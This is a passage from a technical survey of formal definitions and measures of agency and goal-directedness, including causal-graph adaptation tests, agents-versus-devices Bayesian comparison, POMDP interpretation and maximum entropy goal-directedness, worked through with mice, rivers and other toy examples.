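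Kenton and colleagues published two cases in which their own algorithms fail, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues published another in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Each of the remaining cases is an illustration that challenges one condition of the definition.

### A river that changes course

Suppose a river runs to the sea down a valley north of a ridge, and could also run down one to the south. If the floor of the northern valley rises and stays raised, the river eventually cuts a new bed down the southern one and still reaches the sea. If the rise lasts only a year, the river stays in its old bed. So the river, like the mouse, responds to lasting changes.

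The example has three variables for a single year. *L* is the valley with the lower floor, *C* is the valley the river runs down, and *S* is the bay where the river reaches the sea. The only edge between them is *C* → *S*. A lasting change to the land changes the rule for *L* and eventually the rule for *C*, so there is an edge *L̃* → *C̃*.

For this edge to be terminal, the river must keep responding when *L* has no effects on other variables and stop responding when *C* has none. *L* has no children, so the edge is at first marked terminal. The experimenter then cuts *C* off by digging canals that carry the water to the southern bay from either valley, so the course no longer affects where the water ends up. The river still moves when the land changes, because it responds to the ground regardless of where its course leads. The edge therefore loses its mark, and the procedure doesn't label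 the course a decision.

The river counts as an agent again under a different choice of variables. Replace *L* with *H*, the height that the water falls in the first kilometre after the fork. The fall depends on the valley, so there is an arrow *C* → *H*, and the shape of the land is now part of *H̃*. When the land changes, the river moves to the valley with the greater fall. To remove the effect of *C* on *H*, the experimenter gives both valleys the same fall, say 5 metres in one experiment and 20 metres in another. If the river starts in the same bed both times, it stays there. The edge *H̃* → *C̃* therefore passes both tests, and the procedure classifies the river as an agent whose utility is the height of its fall.

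A defender of the definition could describe the river in more detail. Water at the fork runs towards lower ground both before and after the land changes. If the model includes the ground at the fork as an ordinary cause of the river's course, the rule for the course never changes, so the river does not count as an agent. But by the same reasoning the mouse would not count as an agent either, because its learning follows a fixed rule.

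The defender could instead accept that the river is a very simple agent, as Dennett's electrician did with lightning. This is consistent, but the definition would then no longer distinguish agents from things that simply run downhill. The river is therefore a counterexample to the algorithms under some choices of variables. It is also a counterexample to the informal definition if the steepness of its bed counts as an effect of its "action", which the definition doesn't specify.

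### Mechanisms that respond without a decision

The correctness theorem excludes such cases through Assumption 4, under which only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. The recommender's click model satisfies this assumption because the edge into the model isn't terminal. It is less clear whether some cases from evolution satisfy it.

Suppose birds eat the moths that stand out against tree bark. Soot darkens the bark for many years, and most moths in later generations are dark. Let *V* be a moth's colour and *W* whether it survives. Darkening the bark changes the rule for *W*, and the distribution of colours changes in response. If the birds disappear, colour no longer affects survival, and anything else that changes the survival rate, such as a run of harsh winters, favours neither colour. The edge passes both tests, so the algorithms label colour a decision and survival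 a utility.

Everitt would probably accept this result, since he described a reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution. On his view, natural selection is the agent and the moths are not a counterexample. Someone who denies that selection decides anything will say that Assumption 4 is false for moths. In that case the theorem doesn't apply to moths, so they don't refute it, but the theorem can't settle the disagreement either.

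If a "decision" is simply a variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, Assumption 4 is true by definition, and the moths' colour and the river's course (in the model with *H*) are decisions. If the word has an independent meaning, the assumption is a claim about the world that an experimenter has to check in some other way, and Kenton and colleagues do not offer one.

A definition without terminal edges can instead count too many mechanisms as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent, for a given utility function, if it responds rationally for that function whatever the other mechanisms are. They note that every mechanism is then an agent with a constant utility, since all policies are equally good under that utility. Describing a mechanism this way avoids false predictions only by making no substantial ones. They therefore call an agent non-trivial if its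 policy also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

This excludes the rock, whose size never changes, but read literally, it doesn't exclude the river, even in the model with *L*. The river's course responds to the land, and any response is rational for a constant utility, so the river counts as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Kenton and colleagues exclude the river in that model only because they also require its course to stop responding to the land when the course has no effects.

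### A table of stored responses

Imagine a device that takes the mouse's place on the ice. It receives a correct report of how the floor and the cheese work, looks up the report in a table and heads in the direction stored there. The experimenter uses only rules without randomness, as the proof of the theorem does. There are four such rules for the floor and four for the cheese, so sixteen entries cover every combination:

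| What the floor does | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Cheese on both sides | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the device where it heads | right | left | right | right |
| Takes it the opposite way | left | right | right | right |
| Always takes it right | right | right | right | right |
| Always takes it left | right | right | right | right |

Only two of the device's entries are "left", yet it produces the same mechanised graph as the mouse. It responds to the floor and to the cheese. It stops responding to the floor when there is cheese on both sides or on neither, so the edge from the floor rule isn't terminal. It stops responding to the cheese when the floor ignores the device's direction, so the edge from the cheese rule is terminal.

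An experimenter can respond by trying a change that has no entry in the table, such as a floor that works 40 per cent of the time. The designer could add entries, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of causes. Without randomness, a yes-or-no variable can follow 4 rules if it has one yes-or-no cause, 16 if it has two, 256 if it has three and 65,536 if it has four. An experimenter who holds some changes back can therefore expect to detect most tables.

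If a table really did cover everything, the informal definition would count the device as an agent, because it would adapt to any change. The device has nothing like an expectation of cheese, so it is a counterexample for anyone who thinks agency requires one. But Kenton and colleagues don't require a literal expectation. They want to know which systems will keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change, and a device with a complete table would do that as well as an agent, so the reply succeeds.

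The incomplete table is a harder case because the device adapts to sixteen changes and no others, and the informal definition doesn't specify how many are enough. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which predict behaviour well across changed conditions, from spurious goals, which fit only one set of conditions. By that standard, "wants cheese" would be a spurious goal for the device. In a forum post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of degree, which fits the incomplete table better than a yes-or-no test.

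### Agents that do not respond

The test can also miss an agent when nothing the experimenter does gives it a reason to change its behavior. Suppose a climber clips herself to a rope before every climb. The experimenter can change the weather, the route and the height, but can't make clipping on worse than climbing without the rope. Her policy stays the same, so the algorithms find no decision. The test misses the mouse for the same reason if the experimenter can vary both *p* and *q* only between 0.6 and 0.9.

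The climber would stop clipping on if ropes made falls more likely, so the informal definition counts her as an agent. The algorithms would also identify her as an agent if the experimenter could reverse the effect of the rope, as Assumption 5 requires. The case is therefore a counterexample only to the algorithms, and only when the experimenter's powers are limited, as they usually are in practice.

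An agent can't respond to a change it never learns of, as when somebody falsifies a firm's sales figures. Such a firm is not a counterexample to Kenton and colleagues' definition, because they require that the agent be aware of the change. But this requirement makes the definition harder to test, since a failure to respond is evidence against agency only if the experimenter knows that the system could have found out about the change.

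It can also be hard to say whether a system has found out about a change. As Kenton and colleagues note, an experimenter can tell a human about it. For other systems, the experimenter has to separate changes that inform the system from changes that replace its policy. Letting the mouse slip on the new ice informs it, while rewiring its brain so that it heads left doesn't. If a mason enlarges a rock to fit a wider pipe, the rock's size has responded to the pipe, but the mason is the one who learned about it. Kenton and colleagues require only that the agent's policy can respond to the change, which doesn't distinguish informing a system from replacing its policy.

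People who act on principle pose a deeper problem. Suppose a woman never lies, whatever the consequences. If an experimenter changes the consequences of lying, for instance so that a lie would save her job, she still tells the truth. But her principle is about giving true answers, and the experimenter can include that in the model. Let *W* be the word she uses and *T* whether her listener receives a true answer. If everyone adopts a code in which "yes" means no, she changes her word. If a machine replaces her word with a random one before anybody hears it, she has no reason to change. The edge from the rule for *T* to her policy passes both tests, so the procedure identifies an agent that wants to give true answers.

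This reply doesn't work for a monk who raises his right hand every dawn and values the movement for its own sake. He would do it whatever the consequences. To make him act differently, the experimenter would have to change what he values, and may have no way to do that. The informal definition misses him as well, so he is a real counterexample unless the definition covers only agents that act for the sake of consequences. Leventov suggested something similar, replacing the word "agent" with "consequentialist" because most readers already have their own idea of what an agent is.

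The definition accommodates habit more easily. Someone who still locks a door every night after the lock has broken doesn't respond to consequences there, but he does in other situations. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. MacDermott and colleagues likewise hold that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If the sprinkler broke, the man with the lawn would have no agency in a model of his watering, but he could still choose where to walk in his garden.

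Whether the algorithms find an agent can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and walks to it. A causal model of this can have just three ordinary variables, for the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese, or it can add a mechanism variable for each. MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithms find an agent only in the second model, though both describe essentially the same system.

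A defender can answer that the first drawing, by leaving out the mechanisms, also leaves out the experiments, such as testing what the mouse would do if walking towards the cheese made it lose the cheese. The objection therefore doesn't refute the informal definition, since the mouse would adapt however anyone draws it. But it does succeed against using the algorithms to detect agents, because someone must already have decided which variables are mechanisms.

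### Agents that respond badly

The theorem assumes that agents always choose optimally, which real agents don't. But most mistakes don't change the algorithms' result. Suppose the mouse heads in the better direction only 60 per cent of the time. On the original ice, where that direction is right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54, well below the best possible 0.70. Polishing the ice makes left the better direction, so the mouse's chance of heading right falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The algorithms detect this difference between the two distributions and draw the edge.

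They would also draw it if the chance fell from 51 to 50 per cent, provided the experimenter could measure so small a difference. The verdict would be the same for both mice, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises the adaptation definition for being binary in this way. MacDermott and colleagues partly anticipate the problem in their post, writing that the exact criteria for finding decisions and utilities hold for ideal game-theoretic players.

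Mistakes matter more when the mouse's choice has no effect. Suppose the mouse keeps its last habit whenever both directions are equally good. The experimenter lets it learn with the cheese on the right, then carries it to the right-hand square on every trial, and it keeps trying to head right. Later the experimenter lets it learn with the cheese on the left and carries it to the same square, and it keeps trying to head left. Its policy seems to depend on the cheese even though its direction has no effect, so the edge from the cheese rule loses its terminal mark and the algorithms fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

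The experimenter can avoid this error by starting both experiments from the same habit and moving the cheese only while carrying the mouse. This doesn't help with the mouse that always heads for the cheese's usual side, even when it is going to be carried. Most people would call that mouse an agent, though Assumption 3 excludes it. The informal definition includes it, because the mouse adapts on ordinary ice.

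Jørgensen and colleagues don't need Assumption 3. Their definition requires only that the mechanism always gives one of the best policies, so an agent may switch between equally good ones. But with a constant utility every policy is equally good, so their definition also counts the river as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the river, but it also excludes agents that switch policies without a reason.

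### Two agents counted as one

The algorithms can also identify every decision correctly but miscount the agents. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the assistance game, a model of a robot that helps a human. Each of them moves twice. The human knows her own preferences, and the robot sees her moves but not her preferences. They share a utility that depends on all four moves.

The rule for the utility has a terminal edge into each move's policy, so Algorithm 2 groups all four moves and reports one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct and only this last step, which relies on Assumption 1, is wrong.

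They suggest a repair based on "sufficient recall", which holds when no single agent's policies depend on one another in a loop. In the assistance game, the robot needs to know the human's policy to infer her preferences from her moves, and she needs to know the robot's policy to predict how it will respond. If one agent made all four moves, its policies would form a loop, violating the condition, which suggests that there are two agents.

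But a forgetful person could produce the same loop. If someone writes a shopping list in the morning and by evening has forgotten what she wanted it for, she has to work out her reasons from the list. Under the repair, she would count as two agents, or at least be indistinguishable from two people.

Treating the human and the robot as one agent can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose that they move at the same time and both receive 1 if they both go left, 2 if they both go right and 0 if they split up. If each expects the other to go left, neither can do better by going right alone, so they may settle on left. A single agent choosing both moves would go right. (The assumption of a unique solution excludes such cases.)

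Jørgensen and colleagues treat whether a group is one agent as an empirical question. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as an agent could predict the new pollution levels. They compared this model with a baseline that assumed the levels would stay the same.

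| How each country decides | Error when each country is an agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent worked well under the first two rules and was worse than useless under the third. The citizens had different preferences, so a group can behave like one agent without its members sharing a utility. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it suggests that merging agents is sometimes accurate and that terminal edges alone don't show when. The assistance game isn't a counterexample to the informal definition, because that definition doesn't explain how to count agents.

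### An agent with no hold on its own payoff

Kenton and colleagues' other case has two players, and the algorithms miss one of them. The first player's choice affects only the second player's utility, while the second player's choice affects both players' utilities.

For example, Ann places a coin with heads or tails up, and Bob guesses which without seeing it. Bob wins a point if he is right, and Ann wins one if he guesses heads, whichever side is up. Bob's best guess depends on Ann's habits, so there is an edge from her policy to his. The edge from the rule for his points to his policy is terminal, and the algorithms correctly identify his guess as a decision.

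To test Ann, the experimenter changes the rule for her points so that she wins when Bob guesses tails. Algorithm 1 keeps Bob's policy fixed during this test. Her choice then has no effect on her points, so all her policies are equally good, and by Assumption 3 she doesn't switch. There is no edge into her policy, so the algorithms label both her choice and her points as chance variables. If Bob's points depended only on Ann's choice, the algorithms would also fail to identify him as an agent.

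If Ann places the coin without thinking about Bob's habits, she never adapts, and it is reasonable not to count her as an agent in this game. But suppose she realises that Bob will learn from her. If she places heads up more than half the time, he will learn to guess heads, and she will win every round. When the rule for her points changes, she will start favouring tails. She then adapts her policy because its consequences have changed, as the informal definition requires. The algorithms still don't identify her as an agent, because fixing Bob's policy removes the only way her policy can affect her points.

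Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a path exists and that their second and third assumptions rule out agents that use it. They leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their policy, and how to extend Algorithm 2 to them. Such agents are common in ordinary life. One example is a shop that refuses every discount request so that customers stop asking.

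## Measures that compare a goal explanation with a mechanical one

The adaptation definition depends on how a system would respond to changes, but an observer often has only a record of what the system did. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses such a record to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. It compares two explanations of the system's behaviour, one treating the system as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treating it as an agent that picks actions to serve a goal.

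Newtonian physics predicts the parabolic path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. So a network whose weights no longer change can easily count as an agent on this approach, whereas Kenton and colleagues would generally say that it isn't one.

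### From a record to a probability

Many rules and many goals could lie behind a record, so Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average over each class. If *w* stands for the weight of a rule *d* or a utility function *u*, the probabilities of the observed outputs are:

- for devices, *M*_d = Σ *w*_d × P(outputs | inputs, *d*);
- for agents, *M*_g = Σ *w*_u × P(outputs | inputs, *u*).

They consider the two classes equally likely at the start, so Bayes' theorem gives

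P(agent | record) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

Ideally, simpler rules would get more weight. A rule that takes ℓ bits to write as a computer program would get weight 2^(−ℓ), so a rule ten bits longer would get about a thousandth of the weight. But the set of all programs includes planners with a goal built in, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Everything might then look like an agent, because this penalty doesn't apply to the agent class's planning. They propose to compensate by penalising goals more heavily, for instance by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ).

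They also need a model of how an imperfect agent behaves. Theirs takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely. When there are two possible actions and one is always better than the other, a particular sequence of *T* actions, *k* of them the better one, has probability

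1 / ((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*))

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *T*.

### A mouse by hand

Suppose a mouse in a corridor sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, then heads one way without slipping. An observer considers two goals with weight ½ each, getting the cheese and reaching the right-hand wall. The mechanical explanation describes the mouse as a device with a fixed but unknown chance of heading right when the cheese is on the right, and another when it is on the left. The observer treats all values of both chances as equally likely.

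In eight trials, the cheese is on each side four times, and the mouse always heads for it. A device has probability 1/5 of choosing the cheese side all four times in one situation, so *M*_d = 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04. If the goal is the cheese, all eight choices are the better one, and their probability is 1/9, or about 0.111. If the goal is the wall, only four are, and the probability is 1/(9 × 70), or about 0.002. The average of the two is *M*_g = 0.056, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.04) = 0.58.

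The same behaviour over 40 trials raises the probability to 0.84, and over 200 trials it raises it to 0.96. The device explanation requires estimating two habits from the data, while the agent explanation requires estimating only how reliably the mouse pursues its goal.

### Six paths on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules depend only on the cell in front of the triangle and its last move, so there are 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic rules. The agent explanations assume that the triangle knows the whole map and wants to reach one of the four balloons, each given weight ¼. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

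| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
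| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The straight path's difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of the agent explanation. The roundabout path to the blue balloon also favors the agent explanation, because reaching a distant balloon by accident is very unlikely.

The result for the change of balloon depends on how the observer models agents. The agent explanation scores 30.30 if an agent may change its goal along the way, with a probability that falls as the path gets longer. If the agent cannot change its goal, the agent explanation scores 92.14, and the device explanation scores better.

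For the random path, the probability of a device is 0.92, but this isn't good evidence that the path follows a mechanical rule. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The method treats every system as either an agent or a device, so it has to favour one of them even when neither predicts better than guessing.

The experimenters chose the paths, so the results show that the method matches intuition in clear cases, but not that it can recognise real agents. The comparison also favours the agents, because their rules, unlike the device rules, can use the positions of distant balloons.

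### Whether more data answers the objections

The mouse example supports the objection by Kenton and colleagues about a single two-way choice. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always heads right, the probability of the results of eight trials is 1/9 under the device explanation and under each goal. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after a million trials.

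More observations help only if the best action varies. For a mouse that sees the cheese, moving the cheese is enough. The original mouse on the ice sees nothing before it moves, so the experimenter has to change the rules and let it learn. Suppose the experimenter combines the original or the polished ice with cheese that is usually on the right or usually on the left, and records ten moves under each combination once the mouse has adapted. The best direction is right in two combinations and left in the other two. The device explanation needs a separate habit for each combination, so it gives the observed moves a probability of (1/11)^4, or about 0.00007. The agent explanation needs only one goal and, with weight ½ on the cheese, gives them a probability of about 0.012. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.99.

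The other objection concerned the rock that blocks the pipe. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes, and only the observed size blocks the pipe. If the rock is a device with a fixed size, and each size is equally likely, the observed size has a probability of 0.1. If the rock is an agent that wants to block the pipe and has an unknown error rate, that probability is 0.5. The measure therefore assigns a probability of 0.83 to the rock being an agent. Allowing for nine other goals, each requiring a different size, lowers this to 0.5. But blocking the pipe is an obvious goal to consider for a rock inside it, so a sensible choice of weights won't always avoid the mistake.

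Watching the same rock for longer doesn't help distinguish the explanations, but widening the pipe does. The rock stays the same size and no longer blocks the pipe. Together, the two observations have a probability of only 1/54 under the agent explanation, compared with 0.1 under the device explanation, so the probability of an agent falls to 0.16. A passive observer could learn the same thing by waiting for the pipe to wear wider.

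The objections succeed against applying the measure to behaviour under one set of conditions, but they don't refute the comparison itself. Once the record includes interventions, the measure becomes a graded version of the adaptation test and has the same difficulties. The observer has to know that the system could have found out about each change. The measure also rates a frozen network as less goal-directed. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's network would go on playing for territory, and "it wants to win" would predict its moves badly.

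McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. They treat a system as if it were an agent when its behaviour is optimal for some goal in some environment that it might believe it is in. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), reports that every system has such an interpretation, though the goal may be trivial, such as one that is certain to be achieved. For every deterministic system, there is even some combination of goal and environment for which only that system is optimal, so finding a goal that singles out a rock's behaviour does not show that the rock is an agent.

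This rules out a test that checks only whether some goal fits. Orseau and colleagues can reply that a goal tailored to the rock should take about as many bits to describe as the rock itself, so the goal explanation is no simpler than the device explanation. This reply depends on the observer's choice of weights, which they accept, calling the result a subjective probability.

### Reading a goal from a structure

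Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to say whose preferences matter morally in a world described only by physics. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The input is a pattern of cells at a given moment, and the output is a probability for every possible utility function:

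P(utility function | pattern) = P(pattern | utility function) × P(utility function) / P(pattern)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone trying to maximise the utility function would have chosen this pattern. It makes a goal less credible when many patterns serve that goal equally well. For example, suppose one goal has a single best pattern and another has 50 equally good ones, including the same pattern. If the chooser picks a best pattern at random and the goals start out equally likely, seeing that pattern makes the first goal 50 times as likely as the second. For the same reason, Oesterheld wouldn't say that an object wants to increase entropy, since entropy increases almost everywhere anyway.

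Unlike Orseau and colleagues, he has no separate class of devices. He expects meaningless patterns to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which rate all outcomes equally. The imaginary chooser plays the role that designers or evolution play for Kenton and colleagues, but his formula doesn't test whether the choice would have been different. Somebody who wanted to block the pipe would have chosen the rock, so the formula seems open to the same objection. It can't be applied as it stands because it sums over all utility functions, its suggested prior is incomputable, and it doesn't specify how a rational chooser decides.

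### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal states instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the actor receives only indirect signals about a hidden state. Their test takes a complete description of a machine, including how its internal state changes, and a candidate POMDP, and returns yes or no. The machine solves the POMDP if one can interpret each internal state as a belief about the hidden state, such that the beliefs change according to Bayes' theorem and the machine always takes the best action for its current belief.

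One example uses a machine built from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. A state of 0 represents certainty that the hidden state is 2, and the machine takes action 1. In Sondik's problem, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, and signal 1 appears with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If the machine receives signal 1, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 that the hidden state is now 1. The machine's own rule also moves its state from 0 to 0.25, so it takes action 2 next.

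Here the interpretation has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to predict better than the mechanical description the observer already has. The beliefs can also be false, since the check doesn't involve the real environment. The definition therefore includes deluded agents, but it excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately, as most real ones presumably do. Biehl and Virgo note that their approach, unlike that of Kenton and colleagues, ignores how the system came about.

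### Policies that suit many rewards

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures the goal-directedness of a policy as a ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it. The second is the probability of getting the policy by choosing every action at random. For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies. If a policy is the one chosen for 1 in 10,000 random reward functions, its ratio is about 105.

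The ratio is hard to compute directly, so they train a classifier to predict which of the two methods produced a policy. If the classifier gives probability *c* to the reward method, the ratio is *c*/(1 − *c*). They also compare policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, with policies for ordinary random rewards, because pursuing a rare reward should take more foresight.

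Orseau and colleagues ask whether any of a set of candidate goals explains the behaviour better than treating the system as a device. Xu and Rivera give high scores to policies that suit many goals, with random choice as the baseline. MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, also uses a random baseline. But beating a random policy doesn't show that a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanical rule does. A triangle running in circles could score well against a random baseline, because an optimal policy in a deterministic environment often ends up circling through the best-rewarded states.

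In small random environments, the most useful clue for the classifier was how often a policy stayed where it was, which the more goal-directed policies did less. Xu and Rivera next used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary ones, and their classifiers learned to separate the two groups. They then altered 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the scores, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers weren't measuring coherence in this sense, and may have been tracking how often a policy stayed in place.

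They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either every token (a word or part of a word) or only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier that used the models' internal activations correctly ranked the models by how sparse the scoring had been, even on a second set of problems, so the way training scores a model leaves a detectable trace. The experiment had no independent measure of goal pursuit, so it doesn't show that the models with sparse scoring pursued goals any more than the others did.

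## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than a random guess one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. MacDermott and colleagues define it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it or away from it without slipping. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

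Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, we need a model of what a mouse with that goal would do. A perfect mouse is a poor model, because a single move away from the cheese would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues want to allow for imperfect agents with goals, so they construct a model for every level of success a policy can reach.

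### The most random policy for each level of success

Many policies get the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A mouse could go to the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on, or it could always go to the cheese when it is on the right and with probability 0.6 when it is on the left. The goal of getting cheese may explain the success rate, but it doesn't explain why the mouse would do better on one side. So the model should be the policy that has the required success rate and is otherwise as random as possible.

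This is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.50 for *p* = 0.8 and 0 for a certain choice. The mouse that does equally well on both sides has an entropy of 0.50, and the lopsided one averages 0.34, so the first mouse is the model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a further justification. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, predicting with the highest-entropy one keeps the expected error as small as possible.

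When a system makes several decisions, one adds up the entropy of each decision given the information available to the system at the time. The sum must exclude the environment's randomness. Otherwise, as Gleave and Toyer explain, the model would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, a model mouse would seek out slippery ice because slipping makes its path less predictable.

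A short calculation gives the form of the most random policy. Let *m*(*d*) be the probability of action *d* and *U*(*d*) its expected utility in the current situation. The aim is to maximise the entropy, −Σ *m*(*d*) ln *m*(*d*), while Σ *m*(*d*) *U*(*d*) stays at the required level and the probabilities add up to 1. The standard method adds each of these conditions to the entropy with an unknown weight, and β is the weight on expected utility. Setting the derivative with respect to *m*(*d*) to zero gives ln *m*(*d*) = β*U*(*d*) + constant, so

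*m*(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d′*))

where the sum runs over all available actions *d′*.

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best actions become more likely, and a negative β makes the worst ones most likely. The same β applies in every situation the system faces, because there is only one condition on its overall expected utility.

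In this model, the agent makes a mistake less often the worse it is. If β = 2 and three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, their probabilities are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. By contrast, the agent in Orseau and colleagues' model has a fixed chance of choosing something other than the best action, however bad the alternative is.

### From the model to a score

MEG is the advantage of the best such model over a random guess:

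MEG(π) = max_*m* E_π [ Σ_*D* ( ln *m*(*D* | *O*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over the runs that it produces.
- *m* ranges over the most random policies, one for each expected utility that some policy can attain.
- ln *m*(*D* | *O*) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action the system took, given what it observed. The closer this is to zero, the better the prediction.
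- ln(1/*n*) is the corresponding score for a uniform guess among the *n* available actions.
- Σ_*D* adds up the results for all the system's decisions.

The best model of the 80 per cent mouse also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its β solves exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, which gives exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a uniform guess, this average is ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, because the probability the model assigns to its move approaches 1 as β goes to infinity.

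The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | β of the best model | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, because the model depends only on the mouse's overall success rate. Its preference for one side is a regularity in its behaviour, but not evidence that it wants cheese.

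### Scale, sign and evidence

Doubling a utility function doesn't change which choices are better, so it shouldn't change the score. If the mouse's utilities are doubled to +2 and −2, a model with half the old β makes the same predictions. The set of models is therefore the same, and the 80 per cent mouse still scores 0.19, now with β = 0.35. Adding a constant to every utility makes no difference either, because it cancels in the formula for *m*.

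MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The method picks several features of the outcome and finds the most random policy that matches the system on all of them. It then treats the weights in the policy's formula as a utility function, so it can return only a weighted sum of those features. Researchers sometimes put their own utility function into the formula, in effect fixing β at 1. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the prediction score is −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed towards the doubled version. For the 80 per cent mouse, doubling lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than predicting by coin toss.

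Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the score either, since β can change sign to compensate. That is why the table is symmetrical and a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They add that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Everitt also co-wrote, uses a signed scale on which 0 is random, 1 is fully goal-directed and negative scores are worse than random.

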